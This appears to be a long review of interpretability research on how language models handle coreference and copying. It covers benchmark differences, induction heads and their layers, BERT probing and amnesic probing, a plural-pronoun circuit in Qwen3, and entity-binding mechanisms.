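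Datasets also define coreference differently. In "he is the teacher", PreCo's annotators link "he" and "the teacher", but OntoNotes' annotators do not. Porada trained the same kind of system separately on three datasets and tested each version on OntoNotes. The CoNLL F1 was 80.9 for the version trained on OntoNotes, 55.4 for the one trained on PreCo, and 43.3 for the one trained on Phrase Detectives, whose training labels came from players of an online game. The PreCo version predicted 1,158 links of the "he is the teacher" type, while the OntoNotes annotators had marked only a handful. Most of the predicted links count as errors, although many would be correct under PreCo's rules.

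Different rules explain only part of the drop. OntoGUM follows OntoNotes's definition, yet the version trained on OntoNotes still dropped to 66.7 there. Porada attributes part of the drop to how annotators interpreted the guidelines, and unfamiliar kinds of text probably account for some of it. The choice of dataset can also change which system scores higher. Of two systems trained on OntoNotes, one scored higher on four of five other datasets but lower on the fifth, a collection of English literature (64.3 against 65.5).

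The wording of the prompt matters too. Porada found that a smaller Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on the same problems varied across four formats. Two earlier groups, using different prompts, had reached opposite conclusions about whether language models are good at coreference. Gautam and colleagues likewise found large differences between ten phrasings of one question. They also found that the largest version of Google's Flan-T5 did worse when asked to reason step by step.

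Comparing the probabilities of "him" and "her" avoids the problem of question wording, because the model only has to continue a text. This is an advantage in experiments on a model's components. But without context, all the models Gautam and colleagues tested favored "he", so an experiment also needs a matching text in which "her" is correct. Otherwise a model could score well just by favoring masculine pronouns.

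### Why indirect object identification is a different test

Many experiments on model components use indirect object identification (IOI) instead of pronoun resolution. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The usual score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Researchers often group the task with coreference because both mentions of "John" refer to the same person, and a reader uses the giver's identity to work out who received the drink.

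A model can get the answer without knowing anything about giving or who John is, by detecting which name appears twice and outputting the other one. This rule would work just as well on a meaningless string of names. As with "Anna" in the password text, matching the word and identifying the person lead to the same result. Swapping the order of "Mary" and "John" in the first clause rules out always copying the first name, but it doesn't rule out copying the unrepeated one. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how GPT-2 small does the task and found heads that detect the repeated name.

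IOI measures whether a model can retrieve one name from the text while suppressing another that is repeated. This ability may well be useful for coreference, but a component that matters for IOI need not matter for pronouns. IOI isn't a pure test of induction either. The last word before the gap is "to", which earlier came before "the store", so the induction rule predicts "the" rather than a name.

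The task could include pronouns if the second clause began "he gave a drink to". No name would be repeated, so the model would have to connect "he" with John to choose Mary. Changing "he" to "she" should reverse the answer. A model could still succeed by knowing which names are usually men's and which are women's, so the test would cover gender agreement but not the harder reasoning in the city council sentences.

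The table lists how far copying or word matching could take a model on each test, and what control would expose it.

| Test | Could copying or matching alone succeed? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Partly. Repeated names often match, but the two uses of "they" refer to different groups. | Score pronouns separately from names, and report MUC, B³ and CEAF as well as their average. |
| Winograd schemas | No. Always copying the nearer noun gives 50%. | Count a pair as correct only if both sentences are. |
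| WinoGrande | No, where a problem has a twin with the opposite answer. | Use only complete pairs, and drop the faulty problems. |
| GAP | Partly. The nearer name is correct in the example about Nicholas II. | Compare the model with a rule that always picks the nearer name. |
| RUFF without distractors | Yes. The text contains only one pronoun to copy. | Add a sentence about someone with a different pronoun. |
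| RUFF with distractors | Yes, by copying the first pronoun. | Vary which person comes first, remove induction matches, and require a different form, such as "her" after "she". |
| IOI | Yes, by copying the name that appears once. | Replace the repeated name with "he" or "she". |

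## Which layers carry out induction?

Induction takes at least two layers, because one attention head has to record which token came before each position, and another has to look up that record. In the models researchers have examined, the strongest induction heads are mostly in the middle of the network, with a few in the last third. Copying also depends on many weaker heads at other depths. The last layers seem to strengthen predictions that earlier layers have begun, but there is less evidence for this.

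### The two steps

Take the string "zorp blick tam zorp blick" and treat each word as one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes a record of that token into the residual stream. The positions then hold the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | zorp | blick | tam | zorp | blick |
| Record of the previous token | none | zorp | blick | tam | zorp |

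In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, "blick". The query matches keys that contain a record of "blick", and only position 3 has one. The head attends to position 3, copies the token there, "tam", and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues found that when a token has not occurred earlier, induction heads attend to the first token of the text and do nothing.

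They call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head influences the later one through its keys. Write e(j) for the embedding of the token at position j, Q and K for the induction head's query and key matrices, and P for the matrix that the previous-token head applies to what it moves. Leaving out scaling, positional information and all other heads, the attention score from position i to position j is

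score(i, j) = Q e(i) · K e(j) + Q e(i) · K P e(j − 1)

The first term compares the current token with the token at j, which doesn't help here because "blick" and "tam" are unrelated. The second term compares the current token with the one before j. If the matrices make this term large whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the right position even for tokens that never occurred together in training.

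This implies that the matrix in the second term and the matrix that turns an attended token into logits should both match tokens with themselves, and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues checked this in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, where all the induction heads scored near the maximum for both matrices.

Models that store each token's position in the residual stream can use a second method, which also takes two layers. An early head finds the earlier "blick" and copies its position, and a later head attends to the position after it.

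### Why one layer is not enough

All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them has added to it. In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 therefore contains "tam" but nothing about "blick", so the second term of the score is missing. A head could still have learned in training that a certain word tends to follow the current one, and attend to that word if it appears earlier in the text. But it has not learned this about "blick" and "tam", so about the best it can do is raise the probability of every word that has already appeared, including "zorp" and "blick" as well as "tam". In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to do some of this cruder copying.

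*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do the task, so more training would not make up for the missing layer. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to compute something together.

In one argument of this type, one person has a list of n bits, and a second person knows which bit they want. Together they write a text in which every second token is a bit from the list. The second person places a marker just before the wanted bit and again at the end of the text, and puts filler in the remaining gaps. Applying the induction rule to the final marker gives the wanted bit.

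Suppose a one-layer transformer could do this. Each key and value would depend only on the token at its own position, and the final query would depend only on the marker. The first person could then compute the bits' share of every head's weighted sum without knowing where the other marker is, and send only those totals. The message's length in bits would be roughly the number of heads times their dimension times the number of bits per stored value. But a message that lets someone recover any one of n bits must be about n bits long. The product of heads, dimension and precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, as *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) states.

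The argument does not apply to two layers, because the key at each bit can then include a record of the marker before it. The bound does not rule out one very wide layer handling short texts, and it does not determine which two layers a deep model will use. The two layers need not be adjacent, since the record of the previous token can stay in the residual stream until a later head reads it.

### What the simple account leaves out

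Causal scrubbing tests how complete such an account is. Researchers replace every input that the account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model's predictions should hardly change.

In one such test, researchers studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks, focusing on tokens after which induction tends to help. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 increase they could avoid by keeping only the inputs that the simple account requires.

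According to that account, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head. Scrubbing everything else from the values preserved 90% of the benefit, compared with 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. Scrubbing all three at once preserved 35%, so the account leaves out most of what these heads use.

This account omits, among other things, the contribution of other heads in the first layer. Several of them attend mainly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which changes the token's representation in a regular way, and the induction heads rely on the changed version. The matching also uses more than one token. At position 5 in the example, "tam" is a good match because both "zorp" and "blick" come before it, and a position with only "blick" before it would be a weaker match. An account that included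 the other heads and the last three positions preserved 86%.

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that only one first-layer head influenced the induction heads in their two-layer model. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of this result and said that there was more composition between heads than it had shown. The two-step account still holds, but even in a very small model, several heads carry out the first step.

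### Where the heads sit in larger models

Wang lists the five heads with the highest induction scores in each of six models. Layer numbers start at 0, and a head's depth is the share of the model's layers up to and including the one that contains the head.

| Model | Layers | Layers of the five heads | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 50–67% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 7, 9, 11, 12, 18 | 33–79% |
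| GPT-2 large | 36 | 16, 16, 17, 19, 22 | 47–64% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 12 | 6, 6, 8, 8, 8 | 58–75% |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 | 42–75% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 3, 5, 5, 6, 13 | 13–44% |

Only five of these 30 heads are in the last third of their model's layers. Model size doesn't explain why the heads' depth differs between models. In Pythia-2.8B, four of that model's five heads are in the first quarter of the network, while in GPT-2 large they are all near the middle.

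Other studies find induction heads in later layers. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, counted heads that put most of their attention on the correct next token when a model was repeating itself. In Gemma-2B, layer 14 of 18 had the most. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* mentions earlier work on OPT-66B, where induction heads cluster in the middle and deep layers. But in its own results for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, most heads have similar scores at every depth. The average score in the base version of Mistral is 0.54, which would mean that a typical head puts over half its attention on one token out of a thousand or more. That is hard to reconcile with studies in which only a few heads stand out, so I would not rely much on the even spread.

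Another way to locate induction is to follow its effect through the layers without choosing heads in advance. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) gave models a block of 64 random tokens followed by a copy, shrank the embedding of one token by 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the change was largest 64 positions later, where the same token appears again. In later layers, it was largest 63 positions later, where the model has to predict that token.

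In Gemma-2-2B this shift happened mostly between 58% and 77% of the way through the network. In GPT-2-XL it was earlier and more gradual, from about 31% to 63%. In Llama-3.2-3B the largest change moved back and forth several times in the early layers before it settled. These figures show where the information arrives, but they don't show whether the model needs the layers in between. Like the head counts, they suggest that induction usually takes shape around the middle of the network and that the exact depth varies a lot between models.

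### Removing a community of heads

Because a high induction score does not show that a model depends on a head, Wang also approached the question from the other direction, by working out from the weights alone which components could pass information to each other and only then testing what a group of them does. Let W be the matrix with which an earlier component writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix with which a later one reads from it. The strength of the connection is

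C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later component can't read anything that the earlier one writes. If the two matrices had random orientations, C² would average 1 divided by the width of the residual stream, which is 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible connections. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and for the distance between the layers. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the strongest induction heads. In all five, the strongest connection to the keys comes from the same previous-token head in layer 4. The analysis used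 no information about induction, so finding this wiring is good evidence for the two-step circuit.

Wang then mean-ablated parts of this community and measured how much of the induction gain was lost. The induction gain is the drop in loss from a random block to its copy. The controls were five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Gain destroyed | Added loss on ordinary text | Gain destroyed by random sets, median (highest) |
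|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 | 0.5% (1.4%) |
| Previous-token head in layer 4 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 | 5.6% (36.1%) |
| All but the five strongest | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 | 2.8% (3.5%) |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 | 1.9% (4.9%) |

Ablating the previous-token head in layer 4 removes just 1.9% of the gain, so it is not the only head supplying the first step. The 24 remaining heads are not clearly important either, since ablating one random set of the same size did more damage. Yet ablating those 24 together with the previous-token head removes 72.9%. Either the 24 can do the previous-token head's job when it is missing, or they include weaker induction heads that matter once the input to the strong ones is damaged. Wang describes the extra heads as redundant machinery, which covers both possibilities,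 and the ablations do not show which is correct.

Copying clearly depends on this community, but the community may also do much else. Its 30 heads are a fifth of the model's total, and ablating them adds 0.51 nats to the loss on ordinary text, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by about 40%. Some of that added loss presumably comes from lost copying, because ordinary text also contains repetition. Wang ablated only this community, because its function was known, and did not test whether ablating one of the other four would also damage copying.

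Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. For each community there were two kinds of control, random heads with the same distribution over layers and random heads from outside the community with no restriction on layers. (The controls for GPT-2 small differ slightly from those above because the random sets are new.)

| Model | Community size | Five strongest heads | Whole community | Control, same layers | Control, outside community |
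|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is clearest in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of all the heads, and ablating it adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text, so the ablation damages the model generally as well as its copying. The share exceeds 100% because the ablated model predicts the copy even worse than it predicts the first block. The GPT-Neo result can be set aside because ablating random heads there does nearly as much harm as ablating the community.

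The results for Pythia-2.8B are the hardest to interpret. Its community contains more than half the heads in 17 layers, which left too few other heads to build a separate control from the same layers. Half of the control set therefore came from the community, and ablating this set destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Ablating 443 heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, even though they make up a large share of the model's heads. But many of them come from other layers, so the difference could be due to depth as well as to community membership.

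The 4.7% and 3.6% figures for the two larger GPT-2 models also need careful interpretation, because losing a small share of a logarithmic gain can noticeably lower the probability of the right token. In GPT-2 large, ablating the five heads lowers the typical probability of the right token in the copy from 0.79 to 0.55. The model still copies, but less reliably, and the heads that still do the copying are harder to locate than the top five.

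MLP neurons also feed into the circuit, mostly from earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, the neurons with the strongest connections to the induction heads are concentrated in layer 4, which also contains the previous-token head. Ablating the top 100 has almost no effect, but ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removes 19.5% of the gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers.

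Wang's last experiment removes two directions from the residual stream at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. Wang chose these directions because they are strongly connected to positional information and only weakly to the tokens. Removing them eliminated 82% to 96% of the gain in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the first block barely changed, from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, while the loss on the copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. The removal did much more general damage to the Pythia models, adding 8 to 10 nats of loss on ordinary text. Because the experiment removed the directions at every layer, it can't show where in the network they matter.

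### Removing heads from half the layers

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* compares layers at different depths more directly. The researchers showed models 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability each model gave to the word that had followed the repeated word's first appearance, and averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models.

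In instruction-tuned Mistral, this probability was 4.4% with one random head removed and 6.9% with 100 random heads removed. Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores reduced it to 1.4%. The effect was less specific to induction heads in the base version of Gemma, where the probability fell from 7.1% to 0.2% without the induction heads but also fell to 0.5% without 100 random heads.

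The researchers then chose the 100 heads to remove from only the upper half or only the lower half of the layers. In every model, both choices reduced the probability less than removing 100 heads from the whole network. They conclude that the heads responsible for this behaviour are spread across the network's layers.

This counts against the idea that induction happens only in late layers. If all the important heads were in the upper half, removing the top 100 there would have done as much as removing the top 100 overall. But this doesn't show that the two halves contribute equally. Removing heads from one half also lets the other half compensate, and splitting the network in half doesn't distinguish its middle layers from its last ones.

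The task is also a weak test of copying. A single repeated word is little evidence that the rest of the list will follow, and even the highest probability from an intact model is far below the value of about 0.81 that GPT-2 small reaches on a fully repeated block. In a second task, the researchers had models reproduce a list of 14 letters after ten worked examples. Removing 50 induction heads lowered the instruction-tuned Qwen model's probability of recalling the next letter in order from 0.97 to 0, while removing 50 random heads did no harm. However, removing 100 random heads did more damage than removing 100 induction heads, with the probability falling to 0 for the random heads and 0.25 for the induction heads. The comparison of upper and lower layers also removed 100 heads, so part of its effect could be general damage.

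### What the last layers add

The last layers could matter for induction without containing many induction heads. Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons that respond when a model gets stuck repeating itself. They compared each MLP neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30. They used the term "repetition neurons" for the neurons whose activation increased most. In all four models they studied, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

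Setting these neurons to zero stopped the repetition in up to a quarter of the repetitive texts, more than zeroing random neurons did. The model therefore uses these neurons when it repeats itself, but it can usually repeat without them. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer make the model copy. This was a hypothesis, since their main ablations did not treat the two groups separately.

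Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, did separate them in Llama-3.1-8B. They define late layers as the last fifth of the network, rather than the last third, and middle layers as those between 40% and 60% of its depth. They gave the model ten short sequences with arbitrary labels, "Foo" for those with a pattern, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" for those without, and asked it to label a new one.

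Across five such tasks, zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the late layers lowered the model's accuracy on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 percentage points. Zeroing 250 in the middle layers lowered it by 2 to 7 points, and in the early layers by less than 2. Removing the 31 heads with the highest induction scores, regardless of layer, lowered it by 53 to 77 points.

Some of this may be because the model became more likely to answer "Bar", since accuracy on sequences without a pattern often rose when Doan and colleagues removed either the late neurons or the induction heads. Choosing a label is also more complicated than continuing a repeated sequence, so the results are only indirect evidence about induction as a behaviour.

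Removing both the late neurons and the induction heads lowered accuracy on patterned sequences by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues interpret this as a cascade in which induction heads detect the repetition and then activate the late neurons. The order is plausible, because most induction heads come before the last fifth of the network. But removing two components that work independently would also lower accuracy more than removing either one alone. A better test would be to remove only the heads and see whether the late neurons still respond.

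Luick's measurements give the cascade some support. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect of changing a token grew sharply in the last two layers at the position where the model has to predict it, mainly because of the MLP blocks. MLP blocks can't move information between positions, so they must have been processing information that attention had already moved there. However, the size of the change increased sharply while its angle did not, so the increase may partly reflect a general growth in activations.

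The late neurons are not specific to repetition either. When Doan and colleagues removed them, the model also became much worse at translation. With no examples in the prompt, its Czech-to-English score fell by 12 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Removing the middle neurons lowered the score by less than one point and still made the model repeat itself less often.

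## Which layers resolve a pronoun?

In the models studied so far, the middle layers mostly assemble the information about who a pronoun refers to, and a few heads in the last third then help choose the word. There is less evidence for this than there is about induction, and it comes mainly from one circuit for choosing between "them" and a singular pronoun, and from experiments on linking names to objects that involve no pronouns. Older work on BERT placed coreference in later layers than syntax, but it measured where a classifier could find the information rather than where the model used it.

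### Probes and attention heads in BERT

Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations to predict something such as whether two mentions corefer, without changing the model. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can use. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight tasks on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. The coreference probe received only the vectors of the two mentions, for example "Peter" and "him", so anything it learned about how they related to the rest of the text had to come from BERT's processing.

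They started with a probe that had only the embeddings, added BERT's layers one at a time, and recorded how much each new layer raised the score. The "expected layer" for a task is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = sum of (layer number × gain from that layer) / sum of gains

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer raised the score. If layer 4 raised the score by 6 points, layer 12 by 2, and no other layer helped, the expected layer would be (4 × 6 + 12 × 2) / 8, or 6. Parts of speech had the earliest expected layer, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. A second measure, the weight each layer received in a probe with access to all layers, produced the same order.

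However, coming later than syntax did not mean coming in the last layers. For many of the tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to easy examples that a model can solve using shallow statistics. The weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Information about meaning was also generally spread across more layers than information about syntax.

Coreference could appear to need later layers than syntax partly because a pronoun is often far from its antecedent. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the main result but questioned the explanation. The expected layer for coreference rose when they included mentions that were further apart. The same was true of grammatical dependencies, which usually connect closer words. By changing the mix of distances in the test data,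 they could put seven tasks in 196 different orders.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined single attention heads in the 12-layer version of BERT. They took mentions from OntoNotes and checked how often a head's strongest attention from a mention went to one of its antecedents. The best head, in layer 5, did almost as well as a simple system of hand-written rules:

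| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Choose the nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Hand-written rules | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Head in layer 5 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

Word matching does fairly well even on pronouns, because a text often uses "he" several times for the same man. The head scores 17 points higher, so it must do more than match repeated words. But attention alone doesn't show that the head affects BERT's predictions. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to a separator token, and Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would barely change the output. They did not ablate the coreference head to test whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

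### Newer probes

Recent studies have probed much larger models on other tasks. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a consensus that models process syntax before meaning, which its results partly confirm. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that, for general text tasks, activations about 60% of the way through Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models work better than those from the last layer. This fits the idea that middle layers contain much of the useful information about a text, but it isn't direct evidence about pronouns.

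Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form and its grammatical inflection. The dictionary form was easiest to read in the early layers. Inflection was almost equally easy to read in every layer, with accuracy of about 90% or more in English. Inflection includes number, which helps a model choose between "him" and "them". If a probe can read number from every layer, we can't use its success to identify which layer uses number to choose a pronoun.

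Even a clear peak in probe accuracy can be misleading, because a layer also passes on information from earlier layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured how much a layer adds to the one before it:

added information = accuracy using both layers − accuracy using the earlier layer alone

Probes predicted the position of the word that each word depends on grammatically. In English BERT, their accuracy peaked at layer 5, but the largest gain in accuracy came at layer 1. Gains came similarly early in BERT models for six other languages, although the order of the tasks varied. Coreference may not follow the same pattern, since it usually needs more context, but a study that reports only peak accuracy can't rule out that it does.

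### Information that the model doesn't use

A model may also contain information that has little effect on its predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing information from BERT and measuring whether it got worse at predicting words.

They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed from the activations the directions that the probe relied on. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for the final layer of the 12-layer BERT:

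| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

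Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how much the model relied on it. For example, a probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Removing part of speech, which was also easy for a probe to identify, harmed it a lot.

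Word accuracy was so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When BERT could not see the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing phrase boundaries lowered it by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries before the final layer, since removing them with the word hidden had the most effect in layers 5 to 7.

Part of speech shows the same mismatch between where probes can read a property and where the model uses it. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network. A layer can therefore matter for a property even if a later layer gives a better probe score.

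Elazar and colleagues reported how often BERT correctly predicted hidden pronouns, though they did not test coreference. BERT predicted 70% correctly. Removing part-of-speech information reduced this to 33%, while removing random directions reduced it to 62%. BERT evidently used information that helped it recognise where a pronoun belonged, which is a different problem from choosing between "him" and "her".

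The method removes only information that a linear probe can read, and it may remove other information that correlates with the property. Coreference would be harder to remove than part of speech, because it is a relation between two mentions rather than a label on one word. More recent work on pronouns, such as Trinley and colleagues' search for the layers behind pronoun fidelity, intervenes on the model directly.

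### A circuit for choosing "them"

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how models choose between plural and singular pronouns. One of their prompts is "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The natural next word is "them", although "her" is possible. The matching prompt replaces "sister" with "bike", which makes "her" the better choice because people don't usually wave at bikes.

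They generated 300 prompts of each kind. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, the people's genders vary at random, and the verbs, such as "nodded at", suit people better than objects. For the patching experiments, they kept only the "sister" prompts for which the model predicted a plural pronoun.

On a separate set of about 350 prompts, the models' choices resembled human preferences. In Dang and colleagues' regression, the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular was about 0.33 for two names of different genders joined by "and", such as "Mary and David". It was about −0.34 when "with" replaced "and", and −0.53 for a person and an object joined by "and". The model was therefore not predicting "them" after every pair of nouns.

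They then patched activations from the "bike" prompt into the "sister" prompt, one component at a time, and calculated the percentage change in the probability of "them".

They used path patching to isolate a component's direct effect, restoring later components to their original values. (They write "upstream" components in their list of steps but describe downstream ones in the rest of the method, and only restoring downstream components would isolate a direct effect.) Their "indirect effect" is the total effect from ordinary patching. Patching had a considerable effect only at the final token, "at", and at the word that differed between the two prompts. They also tried replacing "and" with "with" instead of replacing "sister" with "bike".

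#### From the output back to the antecedents

The main results are for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 attention heads. Only one attention block, in layer 23, had a direct effect on the probability of "them". Heads 12 and 13 in that layer (L23H12 and L23H13) had the largest effects. At the word "at", L23H12 attends mostly to "Mary" and "sister", and more to "sister". In the "bike" version, it attends mostly to "Mary". Dang and colleagues call these pronoun selection heads and compare them to the name mover heads other researchers found in indirect object identification.

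The more a selection head attended to the second item relative to the first, the more probable the model made the plural pronoun relative to the singular, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads. But these correlations combine both kinds of prompt, so they could mostly reflect the difference between people and objects. The patching results are better evidence that the heads affect the choice of pronoun.

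Dang and colleagues next patched each selection head's query, key and value vectors separately. Replacing the query at "at" had no effect, but replacing the key or value at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them". The two prompts therefore differ mainly in the information stored at "sister" or "bike", not in the head's query.

Several heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 influence the value vector at "sister". The strongest is L17H9, which Dang and colleagues call a plurality formation head. It attends from "at" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". In "Mary and her bike", it attends only as far as "her", and in "Mary with her sister", it gives almost no attention to "sister". Dang and colleagues suggest that this head identifies which people belong together and passes the result to the selection heads.

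This explanation is incomplete because nothing L17H9 does at "at" can change the value vector at "sister", which comes earlier. The attention pattern shows that the head distinguishes suitable groups from unsuitable ones, but it can't explain the path that patching identified. Either the head also influences the later heads through its output at "sister", or another component provides the information there.

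L13H6, a pronoun interpretation head in the middle of the network, links pronouns to their antecedents. In the "sister" prompt, "he" attends to "John" and "her" attends to "Mary". When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end, "them" attended to the whole phrase, especially "and" and "sister". They say the head affects about 25% of the probability difference, but they suspect that it doesn't directly determine the next pronoun.

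#### How far the circuit generalises

Dang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a second template, "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at", and in two other models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium, so the circuit is less likely to be peculiar to one model. But the tests cover only short, artificial sentences with two items in a single phrase. A model might need different heads to resolve "they" when John and Mary are introduced in separate sentences.

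The circuit is also incomplete. Changing a late MLP block strongly affects the probability of "them", but Dang and colleagues don't know what the block does. Part of the decision they attribute to attention heads may therefore happen in the MLP block that processes the heads' output.

Another limitation is that Dang and colleagues track only the probability of "them", which could fall because the model assigns more probability to "her" or because patching damages its predictions in general. The logit difference between the two pronouns would separate these cases better. The "bike" prompts also change two things at once, since a bike is not a person and does not fit well in a group with Mary. Changing "and" to "with" helps because it keeps both people in the sentence.

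Most importantly for the question of separate mechanisms, Dang and colleagues say they can't be sure the circuit is unique to coreference. Their patching is evidence that these heads contribute to choosing "them", but not that the heads do little else.

### Three ways to retrieve an entity

The circuit for "them" does not explain how a model keeps track of many people at once. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied this in *Mixing Mechanisms* using lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one entry. These tasks contain no pronouns, but they are relevant because resolving a pronoun can also require finding a person through something else the text says about them.

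Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe connected entities, such as Tim and tea, as "bound". They found evidence that language models retrieve one bound entity from the other in three ways.

The positional mechanism uses an entity's place in the list. If the question is "What does Tim love?", the model identifies Tim's clause as the fourth and retrieves the food from the fourth clause.

In the lexical mechanism, the model carries the word "Tim" to the end of the question and retrieves the food bound to "Tim". This resembles induction because it depends on a repeated word, but the answer need not be the token right after that word's earlier occurrence.

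The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the list, so the vector at the first "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. Instead, the first "tea" receives a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer, passes it to the final token, and uses it to find "Tim".

#### Separating the mechanisms

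To distinguish these mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token from one text into a run on another. Suppose the original question is "What does Tim love?", with the list above. The other list is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and its question is "What does Ann love?" Each mechanism predicts a different answer when the model continues with the original list:

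| Information in the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of Ann's clause, which is second | Jam |
| The word "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Tea |

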